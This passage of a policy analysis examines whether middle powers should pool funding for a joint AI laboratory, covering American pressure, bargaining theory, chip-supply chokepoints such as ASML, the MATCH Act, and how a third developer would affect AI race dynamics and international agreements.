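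The United States could also threaten members. Brookings says the coalition should expect licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and measures against semiconductor imports under Section 232, an American law that allows tariffs on national security grounds.

American pressure does not always work. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, then US deputy defense secretary, wrote to NATO defense ministers to object to Galileo, Europe's planned satellite navigation system, and EU ministers approved funding for it three months later. They risked American displeasure, but not their supply of satellites. A joint AI laboratory would be more vulnerable to such pressure because it would need American chips from its first day.

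The weakness of any offer from Washington is that the recipient has to trust it. Once the pool collapsed, Washington would have much less reason to keep its promise, and the former members would have no alternative to return to. A sensible government would therefore want chips and working data centres before it left, rather than a promise of future access. That would make the offer slower and more expensive to deliver, but still feasible.

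### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Leicht does not count on Japan, South Korea or Britain, but Brookings would start with Japan and South Korea and let Britain join later. They are discussing different projects. Brookings wants a pool for robotics and industry that would keep working with American suppliers, which gives Washington less reason to oppose it. All three countries signed Pax Silica's declaration of November 2026, and none helped to found EFAI.

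**Britain** has the most to lose in intelligence and defence. It belongs to the Five Eyes, and its nuclear submarines carry American-made Trident missiles from a stock that the two countries share. The British government's AI Security Institute also gets early access to American models for testing, which few other countries have. Leicht considers Britain the ally most likely to qualify for a special exemption, so it would probably get the best offer to stay out of the pool.

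Britain has also seen such an offer go wrong. In September 2025 it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, and American companies promised £31 billion of investment. Washington suspended the deal three months later in a dispute over other trade matters. Britain has joined smaller pools, including the EU's supercomputing programme in 2024, which suggests it is willing to share research facilities as long as it does not have to choose sides.

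**Japan** relies on American protection against China and North Korea and hosts more than 50,000 American troops. It signed its own Technology Prosperity Deal in October 2025. Its main new AI project, Noetra, has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans to train models for robots and factories on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Washington could offer to guarantee the supply of these chips or threaten to delay it, and either would affect Noetra before a coalition had an alternative to offer.

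Japan is willing to develop sensitive technology with Europeans. Its fighter programme with Britain and Italy is at least as demanding as a joint laboratory, and the US Defense Department publicly supported the programme in 2022. Japan's decision on joining would probably depend more on whether the United States objected than on its own attitude to pooling. A coalition that wanted Japan would therefore do well to begin with robotics, where a US objection seems less likely.

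**South Korea** hosts about 28,500 American troops and has a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour. Its exports depend heavily on memory chips, which makes it vulnerable to tariffs under Section 232. It needs a pool less than the other two do, because it already has capable developers. Its science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese, and four more Korean models in the first half of 2026. The government funds several national consortia that compete for its support, and each would presumably resist handing its work to a foreign laboratory.

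Nvidia promised South Korea more than 260,000 chips in October 2025, so it could lose a lot by provoking Washington. Brookings also mentions unresolved problems of trust and technology transfer between South Korea and Japan. The coalition might therefore find it easier to recruit one of them than both.

These are judgements about incentives, and governments can change their minds quickly. Leicht points out that Canada's relationship with the United States has deteriorated, and wonders who would join after another episode or two like the loss of Fable 5.

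### Ways to keep members in

Leicht's main remedy is for members to commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no way to take them back if they leave. Suppose each country in the example above had already paid €8 billion of its €10 billion on these terms. Leaving would now save it only €2 billion, so Washington would have to offer it more than €13 billion instead of €5 billion. The pool would also need only €20 billion more, which two members could afford, so Washington would have to buy out nine of the ten, at a total cost of about €96 billion.

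Galileo is the best precedent, because it recovered once it was funded from a seven-year budget. ITER shows the risk of a treaty that leaves annual payments to national politicians. A fund that held the members' money in advance would be stronger than either arrangement, but parliaments rarely hand over tens of billions of euros before seeing any results.

Leicht would also make members forfeit their shares in the laboratory if they left early. Britain faced a harsh version of this penalty with Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. It had contributed about £1.2 billion by the time it left the EU, lost its role in the secure parts of the system and did not get its money back. The loss did not keep Britain in the EU, though few voters were probably thinking about it. Members are also most likely to leave while the laboratory has no good model, when their shares are worth very little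 and forfeiting them is a weak deterrent. Britain, for example, left Airbus before there was an aircraft to sell. Forfeiture would work better once the laboratory was succeeding.

Tan and colleagues recommend starting with few members. A small group can agree more easily, but the three members of FCAS still could not agree enough to save it. Each member of a small group is also harder to replace. If one of ten equal partners leaves, the others pay 11 per cent more, but if one of four leaves, they pay 33 per cent more. CERN did well with twelve founders because it could make decisions without unanimity. Agreement on what to build seems to matter more than the number of members.

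Most proposals would keep national vetoes out of management. Brookings suggests requiring a supermajority for major spending decisions and leaving technical decisions to professionals. CERN has worked much like this for seventy years. ITER moved towards stronger central management after 2013 with mixed results, perhaps because it kept the national contributions that had made central management so difficult.

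Abolishing fixed work quotas has worked better than one might expect. After the EU took over Galileo, it divided the project into six contracts and opened them to competition. OHB, a fairly small German company, beat a subsidiary of EADS, the parent of Airbus, to the first large satellite order. But the rules also limited how many of the contracts one company could lead and required the winners to subcontract 40 per cent of the work, so politics still influenced who got the work. Governments also have less to lose by leaving when they are guaranteed no work, as suggested by the long survival of ITER, which does guarantee its members work.

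To fill that gap, Brookings proposes that members commit to buying the pool's products and keep access to its computers and models only while they contribute. None of the projects above relied on that combination, though Airbus had early orders from state-owned airlines. These terms would give members a reason to stay without dictating where the engineers worked, provided the models were good enough that members would not want to lose access to them.

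A pool could also ask members for shorter commitments. Airbus's governments funded one aircraft at a time, and CERN let Britain stay out of one accelerator without leaving the organisation. An AI pool could collect the full cost of one generation of models in advance, give every contributor a copy of the weights, and let members decide again whether to fund the next. It is much easier to get two years of funding from a parliament than ten, and Washington would have less time to break up the group before it produced results.

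## Does pooling strengthen the middle powers' hand?

While a pool was training its models, its members would still be negotiating with Washington over chips and access. Many supporters expect the pool to give them leverage even if its models are second-best. That is plausible, but "leverage" is vague, and a pool could cost tens of billions. Bargaining theory makes the claim precise enough to test by separating two effects a pool might have. It might raise the members' fallback (what they get if negotiations fail), and it might lower the leader's.

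### What a project adds to a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational, equally skilled bargainers would divide a gain. If they can split it in any proportion, his rule gives each side what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds.

Suppose a leader and a bloc of middle powers could share an AI project worth 100. Without an agreement, the leader would get 70 and the bloc 10. An agreement therefore adds 20, and if the two sides split that equally, the bloc gets 20 in total. The table shows how the bloc's share would change if it had a project of its own.

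| Situation | Leader's fallback | Bloc's fallback | Added by agreement | Bloc receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 70 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Project helps the bloc | 70 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Project also hurts the leader | 60 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Project is very good | 70 | 35 | Nothing | 35, without a deal |

In any deal, the bloc receives 50, plus half of its own fallback, minus half of the leader's. Lowering the leader's fallback by 10 therefore helps the bloc in the negotiations as much as raising its own by 10.

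These figures don't yet subtract the project's cost. Raising the bloc's fallback by 10 improves the deal by only 5, so a project built only for bargaining leverage must raise the fallback by more than twice its cost to be worthwhile. At a cost of 8, the bloc would end up with 17 in the second row, which is worse than having no project, and 22 in the third. The project is worth more if the talks might collapse anyway, because the bloc would then keep the full 10. With an even chance of collapse, the average benefit is 7.5.

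The bloc could also wait and build only if the talks failed. Its fallback would be 12, the project's value of 20 minus its cost of 8, and it would get 21 from the deal without spending anything. That beats building first, but only if the leader believes that the bloc could build in time. Leicht expects a frontier model to take about two years from launch even if all goes well. Reserving sites, agreeing on each member's share of the budget and employing a core team would make the threat to build more believable at a small fraction of the project's full cost. EFAI could help make that threat believable even if none of its research succeeds.

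In the last row, the fallbacks add up to 105, so both sides do better apart. That is a good result for the bloc if the project didn't cost too much. But ministers who have praised their laboratory for years may think they are in the last row when they are in the second. They would then hold out for more than 35, although the leader would do better alone than by giving more than 30, and the bloc would end up with 20 instead of 25.

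A joint AI laboratory gives its members a better alternative to a deal with the leader if its models can take over work that American models do. It leaves the United States worse off without a deal if American developers lose customers, researchers or supplies because of it. Airbus's sales to airlines had both effects before the 1992 aircraft agreement.

Governments could measure the change in their own fallback by switching a few ministries to the pool's models for a week and recording which work stopped. They could estimate the leader's loss from American developers' sales to member countries. If the bargaining argument is right, Washington should offer members better terms than it offers similar countries outside the pool, and improve them after the pool releases a good model. If terms instead improved just after a summit, for members and non-members alike, that would be evidence against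 the argument.

### Alternatives that matter only if someone would use them

Nash's rule predicts the result of bargaining without describing the process. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models of that process, in which two sides take turns making offers and a deal loses value the longer it takes. If both sides are equally patient and the offers follow quickly, they share the gain equally. But if delay reduces the deal's value twice as fast for the bloc as for the leader, the bloc gets only a third. A domestic model could make its owners less desperate to settle during a cut-off.

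These models lead to Nash's rule when delay does little harm, but Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that economists must choose the right fallbacks when applying it. If the two sides agree because delay hurts them, the right fallback is what each gets while the talks continue (its disagreement payoff). An outside option, which a side can take only by leaving the talks for good, affects the outcome only if it is better than the deal on offer.

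In the first row of the table, the bloc gets 20. If it had an outside option worth 18, the deal would stay at 20, because the leader knows the bloc would lose by walking out. If the outside option were worth 25, the leader would raise its offer only to 25, because that is enough to keep the bloc from leaving. Treating the same 25 as a disagreement payoff would wrongly predict 27.5. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) supports this distinction. In its laboratory test, the prediction that outside options matter only if a bargainer would really leave did well against the conventional prediction.

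If a pool's members can run its models during a dispute and return to American ones afterwards, the models improve their disagreement payoff, and even a mediocre model helps a little. Washington could change that by making access to American models conditional on closing the pool's laboratory. The draft American letter on Pax Silica that Reuters obtained in August pointed in this direction. The laboratory would then be an outside option, and it would improve the members' terms only if it were worth more to them than access to American models.

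Forethought recommends threatening to turn to China. That threat is also an outside option, since a country that sold China its chipmaking equipment could hardly expect to keep American access. It helps only countries that would be better off with China, and most American allies are very unlikely to be.

An outside option can matter more when negotiations might break down by accident. In the 1986 paper's second model, the two sides hurry because the talks could end at any moment, and each side's fallback is what it would have after a breakdown. Talks with Washington fit this model fairly well. Britain's technology deal, for example, stalled over a quarrel about other trade matters. A shared laboratory could therefore get its members a better American deal, even if they would never choose the laboratory over that deal, because both sides know the members might end up relying on it.

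### When suppliers should bargain together

So far the bloc has acted as one, but that is not always in its members' interest. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm that negotiates with two groups of workers, who decide beforehand whether to form one union or two. In the model, the groups organise jointly if the firm can replace one with the other, and separately if it needs both.

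The same reasoning applies to two countries that supply a chipmaker. Suppose their supplies are worth 10 to the chipmaker together and 8 if it has only one of them, ignoring production costs. In separate talks, each country expects the other to reach a deal, so its own supplies add only 2. Each gets half of that, for a combined total of 2. If they negotiate jointly, the chipmaker has nothing without a deal, so the countries get half of the full 10, which is 5.

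Suppose instead that one supply alone is worth only 2. Each country adds 8 when the chipmaker already has the other supply, so each gets 4, or 8 in total. A joint deal would still bring them 5 in total. The countries therefore do better by bargaining jointly when one supply alone is worth more than half as much as both.

Most of what middle powers offer the United States is replaceable. An American developer that dislikes the terms in Norway can build its data centre in Canada or the Gulf, and one ally's investment can replace another's. Countries that offer sites, electricity and money would gain from agreeing on common terms, but at present they mostly compete with one another. Governments could form this kind of pool without training any models.

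The chokepoints in the chip supply chain are closer to the second example. A factory cannot make up for a lack of memory chips with more lithography machines. By Horn and Wolinsky's reasoning, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could each get more by negotiating alone, which may help explain why they have not formed a cartel.

But separate deals in the second example leave the chipmaker with only 2 out of 10, so it has a strong motive to find other suppliers. The model also assumes that a breakdown in talks does a supplier the same harm whether it negotiates alone or jointly. A country that defies Washington alone may face retaliation it could not bear, whereas a group could share the losses. Joint action can therefore make sense even for indispensable suppliers, more for protection against retaliation than for a better price.

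### Who holds the chokepoints

Each of the three chokepoints that advocates mention most often has a different weakness.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | Dependence on the United States | How fast the United States could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands, with German suppliers | Very high, including the light source | Many years |
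| Materials such as photoresist | Several Japanese companies | Lower for production, high for defence | Months to years, depending on the material |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | High, through American tools and design software | Partly from Micron, fully only after years |

ASML's machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that print with it. *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), puts their starting price at about $220 million and finds no credible second supplier. It estimates that creating one would take years, because a rival would need both the designs and the practical knowledge that ASML's engineers have built up over decades.

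Yet much of an EUV machine is American. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary develops inspection tools in San Jose. ASML also licenses EUV technology from the US Department of Energy. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and lasers, so Europe controls several essential parts, but not all.

Washington claims authority over many such products under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. The rule lets it block ASML from selling a machine to China but not force ASML to deliver one to a factory in Taiwan or Arizona. If the Dutch withheld EUV machines, Washington could hold back the light sources in response, and nobody would get a machine.

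Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines expose. The food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the thin insulating film used to package advanced processors. Chipmakers spend months testing a new supplier's material before using it in production, so losing a supplier of even a cheap chemical can delay production.

Japan's experience suggests that such power fades quickly. In 2019 it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime labour. Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing by drawing on stocks, buying photoresist from Belgium and helping Korean firms make more chemicals themselves. Japan never stopped the exports completely, so this was a mild test, but the controls left some Japanese suppliers with less business in Korea.

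South Korea's strength is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Micron, an American company, also makes it but could not expand quickly enough to replace both Korean producers. However, Korean factories use American equipment, and in December 2024 the United States relied on that to restrict sales of the memory to China even when the chips came from South Korea. As with ASML, the United States can block sales but cannot compel them.

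### What ASML has done for the Dutch

The best evidence on whether a chokepoint affects American decisions comes from talks between 2022 and 2024, when Washington wanted the Netherlands to restrict sales to China of ASML's immersion DUV machines, which are a generation older than EUV. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who formerly led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments. Dylan chose ASML because it should give a middle power influence if any chokepoint does.

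The Dutch seemed to do well at first. In October 2022 Washington restricted American equipment makers, as the Dutch had wanted. The Netherlands reached an unpublished deal in January 2023 but didn't introduce its own controls until June, and then let ASML keep shipping under licence. ASML reportedly sent 21 immersion machines to China in October 2023 and another 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

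The account from the interviews is less flattering. Washington would not have restricted American firms unless it expected to hurt Chinese chipmaking, and the American and Dutch governments had agreed the timetable in advance. When American officials learned how much ASML was shipping, they objected, and the Dutch revoked some of its licences in January 2024. By then, Washington had also extended its own controls to some less advanced ASML machines.

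The United States could have imposed its rules on ASML from the beginning. None of the former US officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting. They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and several regretted not pushing harder. A president who cared less about alliances would have had little reason to be as patient.

This evidence is limited because former officials may not like to admit that a small ally worried them, and because the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers. The case shows that owning a chokepoint did not by itself intimidate Washington, but it is weaker evidence of what an explicit threat from a large coalition would do.

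Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if three conditions hold: the leader cannot easily replace what the middle power controls, a cut-off would hurt the leader more than the middle power, and the middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough. ASML clearly meets the first condition. The Netherlands probably fails the other two, because an embargo could ruin its most valuable company and it relies on the United States for defence.

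China meets all three in rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and many electronic parts. It tightened its export controls on them in 2025, and that autumn Washington agreed to suspend for a year a new rule that would have extended its restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. A chokepoint can therefore change American policy, but China also has a huge economy and does not depend on American troops.

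### The MATCH Act

A bill now in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would demand more of the Dutch. It would make allies match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China or face unilateral American controls. ASML would have to stop selling new immersion machines in China and stop servicing those already installed there. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the potential loss at up to $9 billion in sales.

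European and Dutch diplomats and the Dutch royal family lobbied against the bill, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA. The bill looked unlikely to pass until November, when a scandal weakened Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the most influential American opponent of tighter controls. Reiners reports that Congress now seems set to include the measure in the annual defence bill. It is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved before the scandal, since Huang's influence may have been protecting ASML.

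The Dutch government told Politico that the US bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was now working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. These details come from Reuters and Bloomberg reports quoted in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), published by a Chinese state newspaper that clearly welcomed the dispute.

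EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič defended Europe's own export controls as effective, with "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to the US Congress, warning that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect. *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) describes the letter as part of an unusually coordinated effort. By 5 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten had also announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

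Congress has not settled the matter, but the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the world's strongest chokepoint, is directing its political effort at avoiding new American demands rather than using the company to obtain access to models. European threats might also carry less weight in Congress than in the White House, because members of Congress do not have to deal with the diplomatic consequences.

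If the bill passes, the president will decide how strictly to apply it. Reiners thinks Trump's wish for good relations with Xi Jinping could lead him to ignore its toughest provisions. This discretion would give the Netherlands a reason to seek lenient treatment, perhaps by staying out of AI projects that Washington dislikes. The Netherlands is a founder of EFAI, so the bill could affect a pool's cohesion even though it never mentions AI models.

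### Leicht's plan to deter a chip embargo

Leicht agrees that chokepoints are of limited use under normal conditions. He wants a coalition to use them only to keep American chips flowing to its joint laboratory. Washington could easily impose an embargo, because the chips come mainly from one American company and plenty of American buyers would take them instead. Leicht even thinks the United States might sell to China while refusing its allies, because sales discourage China from building its own chip industry, which is less of a concern with the allies.

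His "coercion shield" would work by retaliation. If Washington stopped the sales, the coalition would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory chips. Leicht thinks this has a better chance of working than the usual proposals to use ASML as leverage, because the whole coalition would have agreed to it beforehand. The coalition would also be asking for little, since the United States would only have to let a profitable trade continue. The threat would also put pressure on Nvidia, which cannot make chips without these supplies and would presumably lobby for a solution.

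The earlier example shows when the plan would help. With the project in place, the fallbacks were 70 for the leader and 20 for the bloc, and the bloc received 25. Suppose that an embargo and the retaliation for it would cut the leader's fallback to 60. If they also cut the bloc's to 15, the bloc gets 27.5, which is more than it would get without the threat. If they cut the bloc's to 5, it gets only 22.5. The shield works only if it hurts the United States more than the coalition, which restates Dylan's condition about costs.

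Withholding new EUV machines might not affect Nvidia for a year or more, because each machine takes months to install and then more months to produce chips in quantity. The laboratory would be affected by the loss of new chips much sooner, though it would keep those it had. Withdrawing ASML's service engineers would work faster, because the machines need constant expert maintenance. But the customers most affected would be TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, and the coalition needs the goodwill of both places. TSMC also makes the Nvidia chips that the laboratory would be trying to buy.

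A coalition could afford to replace all of ASML's revenue for three months. If China accounts for about a fifth of that revenue, as Reiners reports, and for up to $9 billion of sales, the company takes in roughly $45 billion a year. Three months of revenue would therefore be about $11 billion, or 2 per cent of Leicht's budget for the whole project. Compensating ASML for customers who left permanently would be harder. Sim and colleagues warn that even the threat of an embargo speeds up the search for substitutes, and that losing one of its few major markets could destroy ASML.

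The plan also depends on who joins. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would lack most of the memory chips and many of the materials. The EU, Canada and Australia would still have ASML, its German suppliers and a range of minerals. That is enough to cause serious harm, but nearly all the immediate pressure would fall on the Netherlands and Germany.

Leicht expects the United States to respond in other areas, such as trade and security cooperation. It could raise tariffs, delay spare parts for the F-35 fighters that the Dutch air force flies, or question its commitments to NATO. In the bargaining models, a threat is credible only if carrying it out would benefit the side making it. American officials know that a Dutch prime minister who had to choose between chips for a laboratory and protection from Russia would probably choose protection.

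The EU can make its threats somewhat more believable by not leaving the decision to any one government. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since the end of 2023, lets it restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure against a member state, and no single member can veto its use. Most governments would still have to accept the risk of retaliation on behalf of a laboratory that might not have produced anything yet.

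Leicht calls the shield a highly risky bet. The coalition would use up its best bargaining assets protecting its own laboratory, leaving little to trade for access to American models. He also relies on American officials believing that they are far ahead and that the European project is harmless. They would believe this only while the laboratory was doing badly. Its first impressive model would strengthen the members' fallback but also give Washington a reason to stop selling it chips.

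### Nvidia as an ally

In June, Leicht considered Nvidia's influence the coalition's strongest asset, but that influence has since weakened considerably. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia opened an investigation into Huang on 8 November over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed. Megaspeed, nominally a Singaporean company, had bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese firms. The US government suspects the executive of being a Chinese spy.

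In the following weeks, lawmakers from both parties demanded evidence of what the government had told Nvidia about Megaspeed. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang admitted after 11 hours of questioning in Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said the company had not known. Reiners says Huang almost single-handedly persuaded Trump to enforce chip controls loosely. A coalition would now be asking for help from a company that is itself under scrutiny in Washington.

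Nvidia's commercial interest in the project may have grown, however. If Congress closes off more of the Chinese market, a democratic coalition that wants 3 million chips becomes a more valuable customer, and one much easier to defend in public than Chinese buyers. But chips are scarce, and as long as American developers will buy everything Nvidia can produce, the company has little reason to fight for one more buyer. Its support would help the coalition most if demand slowed, but governments would probably be least willing to spend $500 billion on AI then.

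### Whether pressure changed American terms in 2026

The US government soon lifted the June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Winter-Levy mentions the reversal but does not attribute it to foreign pressure. American organisations regained access to Mythos first, which would be surprising if allied protests had been decisive.

Countries that bargained separately, such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, have made some gains, but more through purchases and investments than through pressure.

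One American retreat did follow joint European pressure, but it concerned tariffs. In January Trump threatened eight European countries with new tariffs because they opposed his plans for Greenland. The EU prepared to retaliate against €93 billion of American goods, and he dropped the threat within days. Falling share prices and opposition at home may have mattered as much. Still, the EU had a credible response that it could carry out without any American parts.

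The MATCH Act could provide better evidence within months. If the EU names specific countermeasures and Congress then drops the provisions on ASML, or the White House declines to enforce them, that would suggest that joint pressure works. If the Dutch get an exemption through a private deal, that would be evidence for bargaining separately. If the United States imposes the restrictions and the EU does nothing, it would be hard to believe that the same governments would start an embargo to protect a joint laboratory.

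## Does a third project help or hinder a global agreement?

A pool might affect the prospects for a global agreement as well as win its members better terms. Some of the people most worried about AI want an international agreement that limits how fast, or how far, anyone develops it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 paper, gives the usual reason, which is that an arms race could end with humanity losing control of AI, so that no state would win. An agreement might cap training compute, require tests before release or oblige governments to report accidents. At present an agreement would have to cover developers in two countries, and a successful joint laboratory would add a third party.

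### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known argument against extra developers. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

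A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, because teams usually differ in skill by more than any of them could gain by cutting safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or choose full safety if µ is at least en. Adding a team leaves the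 gain unchanged but reduces the expected loss, because each team is less likely to have won anyway, so teams have more reason to cut safety.

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Three teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Three teams, µ = 4 |
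|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 63% | 5% | 3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

A third team usually makes things worse, but it helps when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The model is weaker evidence against a middle-power laboratory than it looks, because its teams are developers rather than countries, and several companies are already racing. In the first row, with µ = 1, going from seven teams to eight raises the risk only from 71 to 75 per cent. In the model, every team also has the same odds of being capable, whereas a pool would start well behind. When every team's capability is public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a pool in third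 place would not affect it. The pool would increase the risk once it came close to overtaking the runner-up, which is also when it would start to be useful to its members.

Armstrong and colleagues think the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, and they suggest joint projects as a way to reduce enmity. A pool that absorbed Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha would be a kind of merger, but none of these companies is close enough to the frontier for its absence to reassure the other teams. The model implies that joining a leader in something like Forethought's international project would do more good.

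### Consent, inspection and theft

An agreement needs every serious developer's consent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence is in a superpower's own interest when the expected harm from losing control exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. But two governments that had reached this conclusion would still want to know what a third capable developer intended to do.

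Nuclear history has examples of both kinds of third party. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Britain had been the third country to build a bomb, and its prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had pushed hard for the treaty. France, the fourth, refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

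Timing partly explains the difference. By 1963 Britain had a working arsenal and access to American designs, while France and China still needed tests to catch up. A joint AI laboratory that started in 2027 would be in France's position for its first years. Its members would have paid for the chips but would not yet have a frontier model, so a freeze would keep them behind. Committing the money in advance helps hold a pool together, but it would also make members even less willing to stop. The French and Chinese refusals did not prevent the 1963 treaty, though, so a lagging holdout may weaken an agreement without preventing it.

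Inspection would be a smaller problem, since inspectors who can check dozens of American and Chinese data centres can check a few more. Theft is potentially a bigger one. Giving each member a copy of the weights is safer for the members, but each copy is another target. If ten governments each had a 3 per cent chance per year of losing their copy to spies, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be 26 per cent. How much this matters again depends on how good the model is, because a thief who can download a similar one has no reason to steal it. EFAI, which intends to do open research, will have little worth stealing.

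### What a pool could contribute

Abecassis and colleagues expect the opposite effect. They argue that a partnership would stop the United States or China from setting the rules alone, and that showing countries can develop frontier AI together would strengthen the case for international cooperation. Some of the possible contributions do not require a frontier model:

| Contribution | Does it need a frontier model? |
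|---|---|
| One negotiator instead of many | No |
| Members that make it harder to withhold the technology | Yes, since nobody needs a model that is no better than the free ones |
| A standard for reliable AI | Mostly, since customers and researchers must prefer the pool's work |
| Verifying what the leaders do | No, but it needs experts, some compute and access to the leaders' sites |
| Mediating between the leaders | No |

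Trade talks offer a familiar example of the value of a single negotiator. The European Community bargained as one party in the Kennedy Round of 1964 to 1967, which cut industrial tariffs by about a third. But a bloc's position is hard to change because its members have already compromised to reach it. In the later Uruguay Round, a dispute between the Community and the United States over farm subsidies helped delay a deal by three years.

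According to the argument about withholding, a single state faces few internal obstacles to keeping a technology to itself, whereas partners with different interests would find a blanket ban hard to maintain. That is good for customers but would be less good for a safety agreement, which may require developers to withhold a model that helps people make weapons. Nine members might want to withhold it while the tenth wanted to sell it.

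Abecassis and colleagues hope standards will rise through a "race-to-the-top" in which developers have to act more responsibly to attract scarce researchers. Many researchers dislike the leading companies' secrecy, but so far too few have left to change how those companies behave. Europe has influenced standards without a frontier model. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act contains the first binding rules aimed at frontier companies.

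### Seeking limits instead of building

Another group thinks middle powers should use their influence to stop the race. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers what happens if AI soon does most AI research and no international agreement prevents dangerous development. Whoever has the best research AI would then also improve fastest, so the superpowers would race for a lead large enough to overwhelm everyone else. The paper predicts one of three outcomes:

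- One superpower achieves dominance that nobody can challenge.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, and starts a major war.
- Somebody loses control of a powerful AI system, with results as bad as human extinction.

Middle powers lack the resources to win this race. The paper also argues that probably none of them could deter the superpowers from racing by acting alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A few middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat would not be very credible, because research has no obvious point at which to carry it out and a nuclear strike cannot be escalated gradually.

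The remaining option is an alliance with one superpower, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to win, keep control of its AI, avoid a war and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance, all four would happen only 41 per cent of the time.

The paper also briefly considers a future in which progress stalls before AI can determine the outcome of a war. Middle powers would still be vulnerable, because if American or Chinese companies automated much of their economies, they would lose diplomatic influence as well as work.

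*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the same group, proposes a coalition that can start without either superpower. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Anyone who continued dangerous research outside a verification system would face penalties rising from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. All members would act at the same time so that no single member became the target of retaliation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

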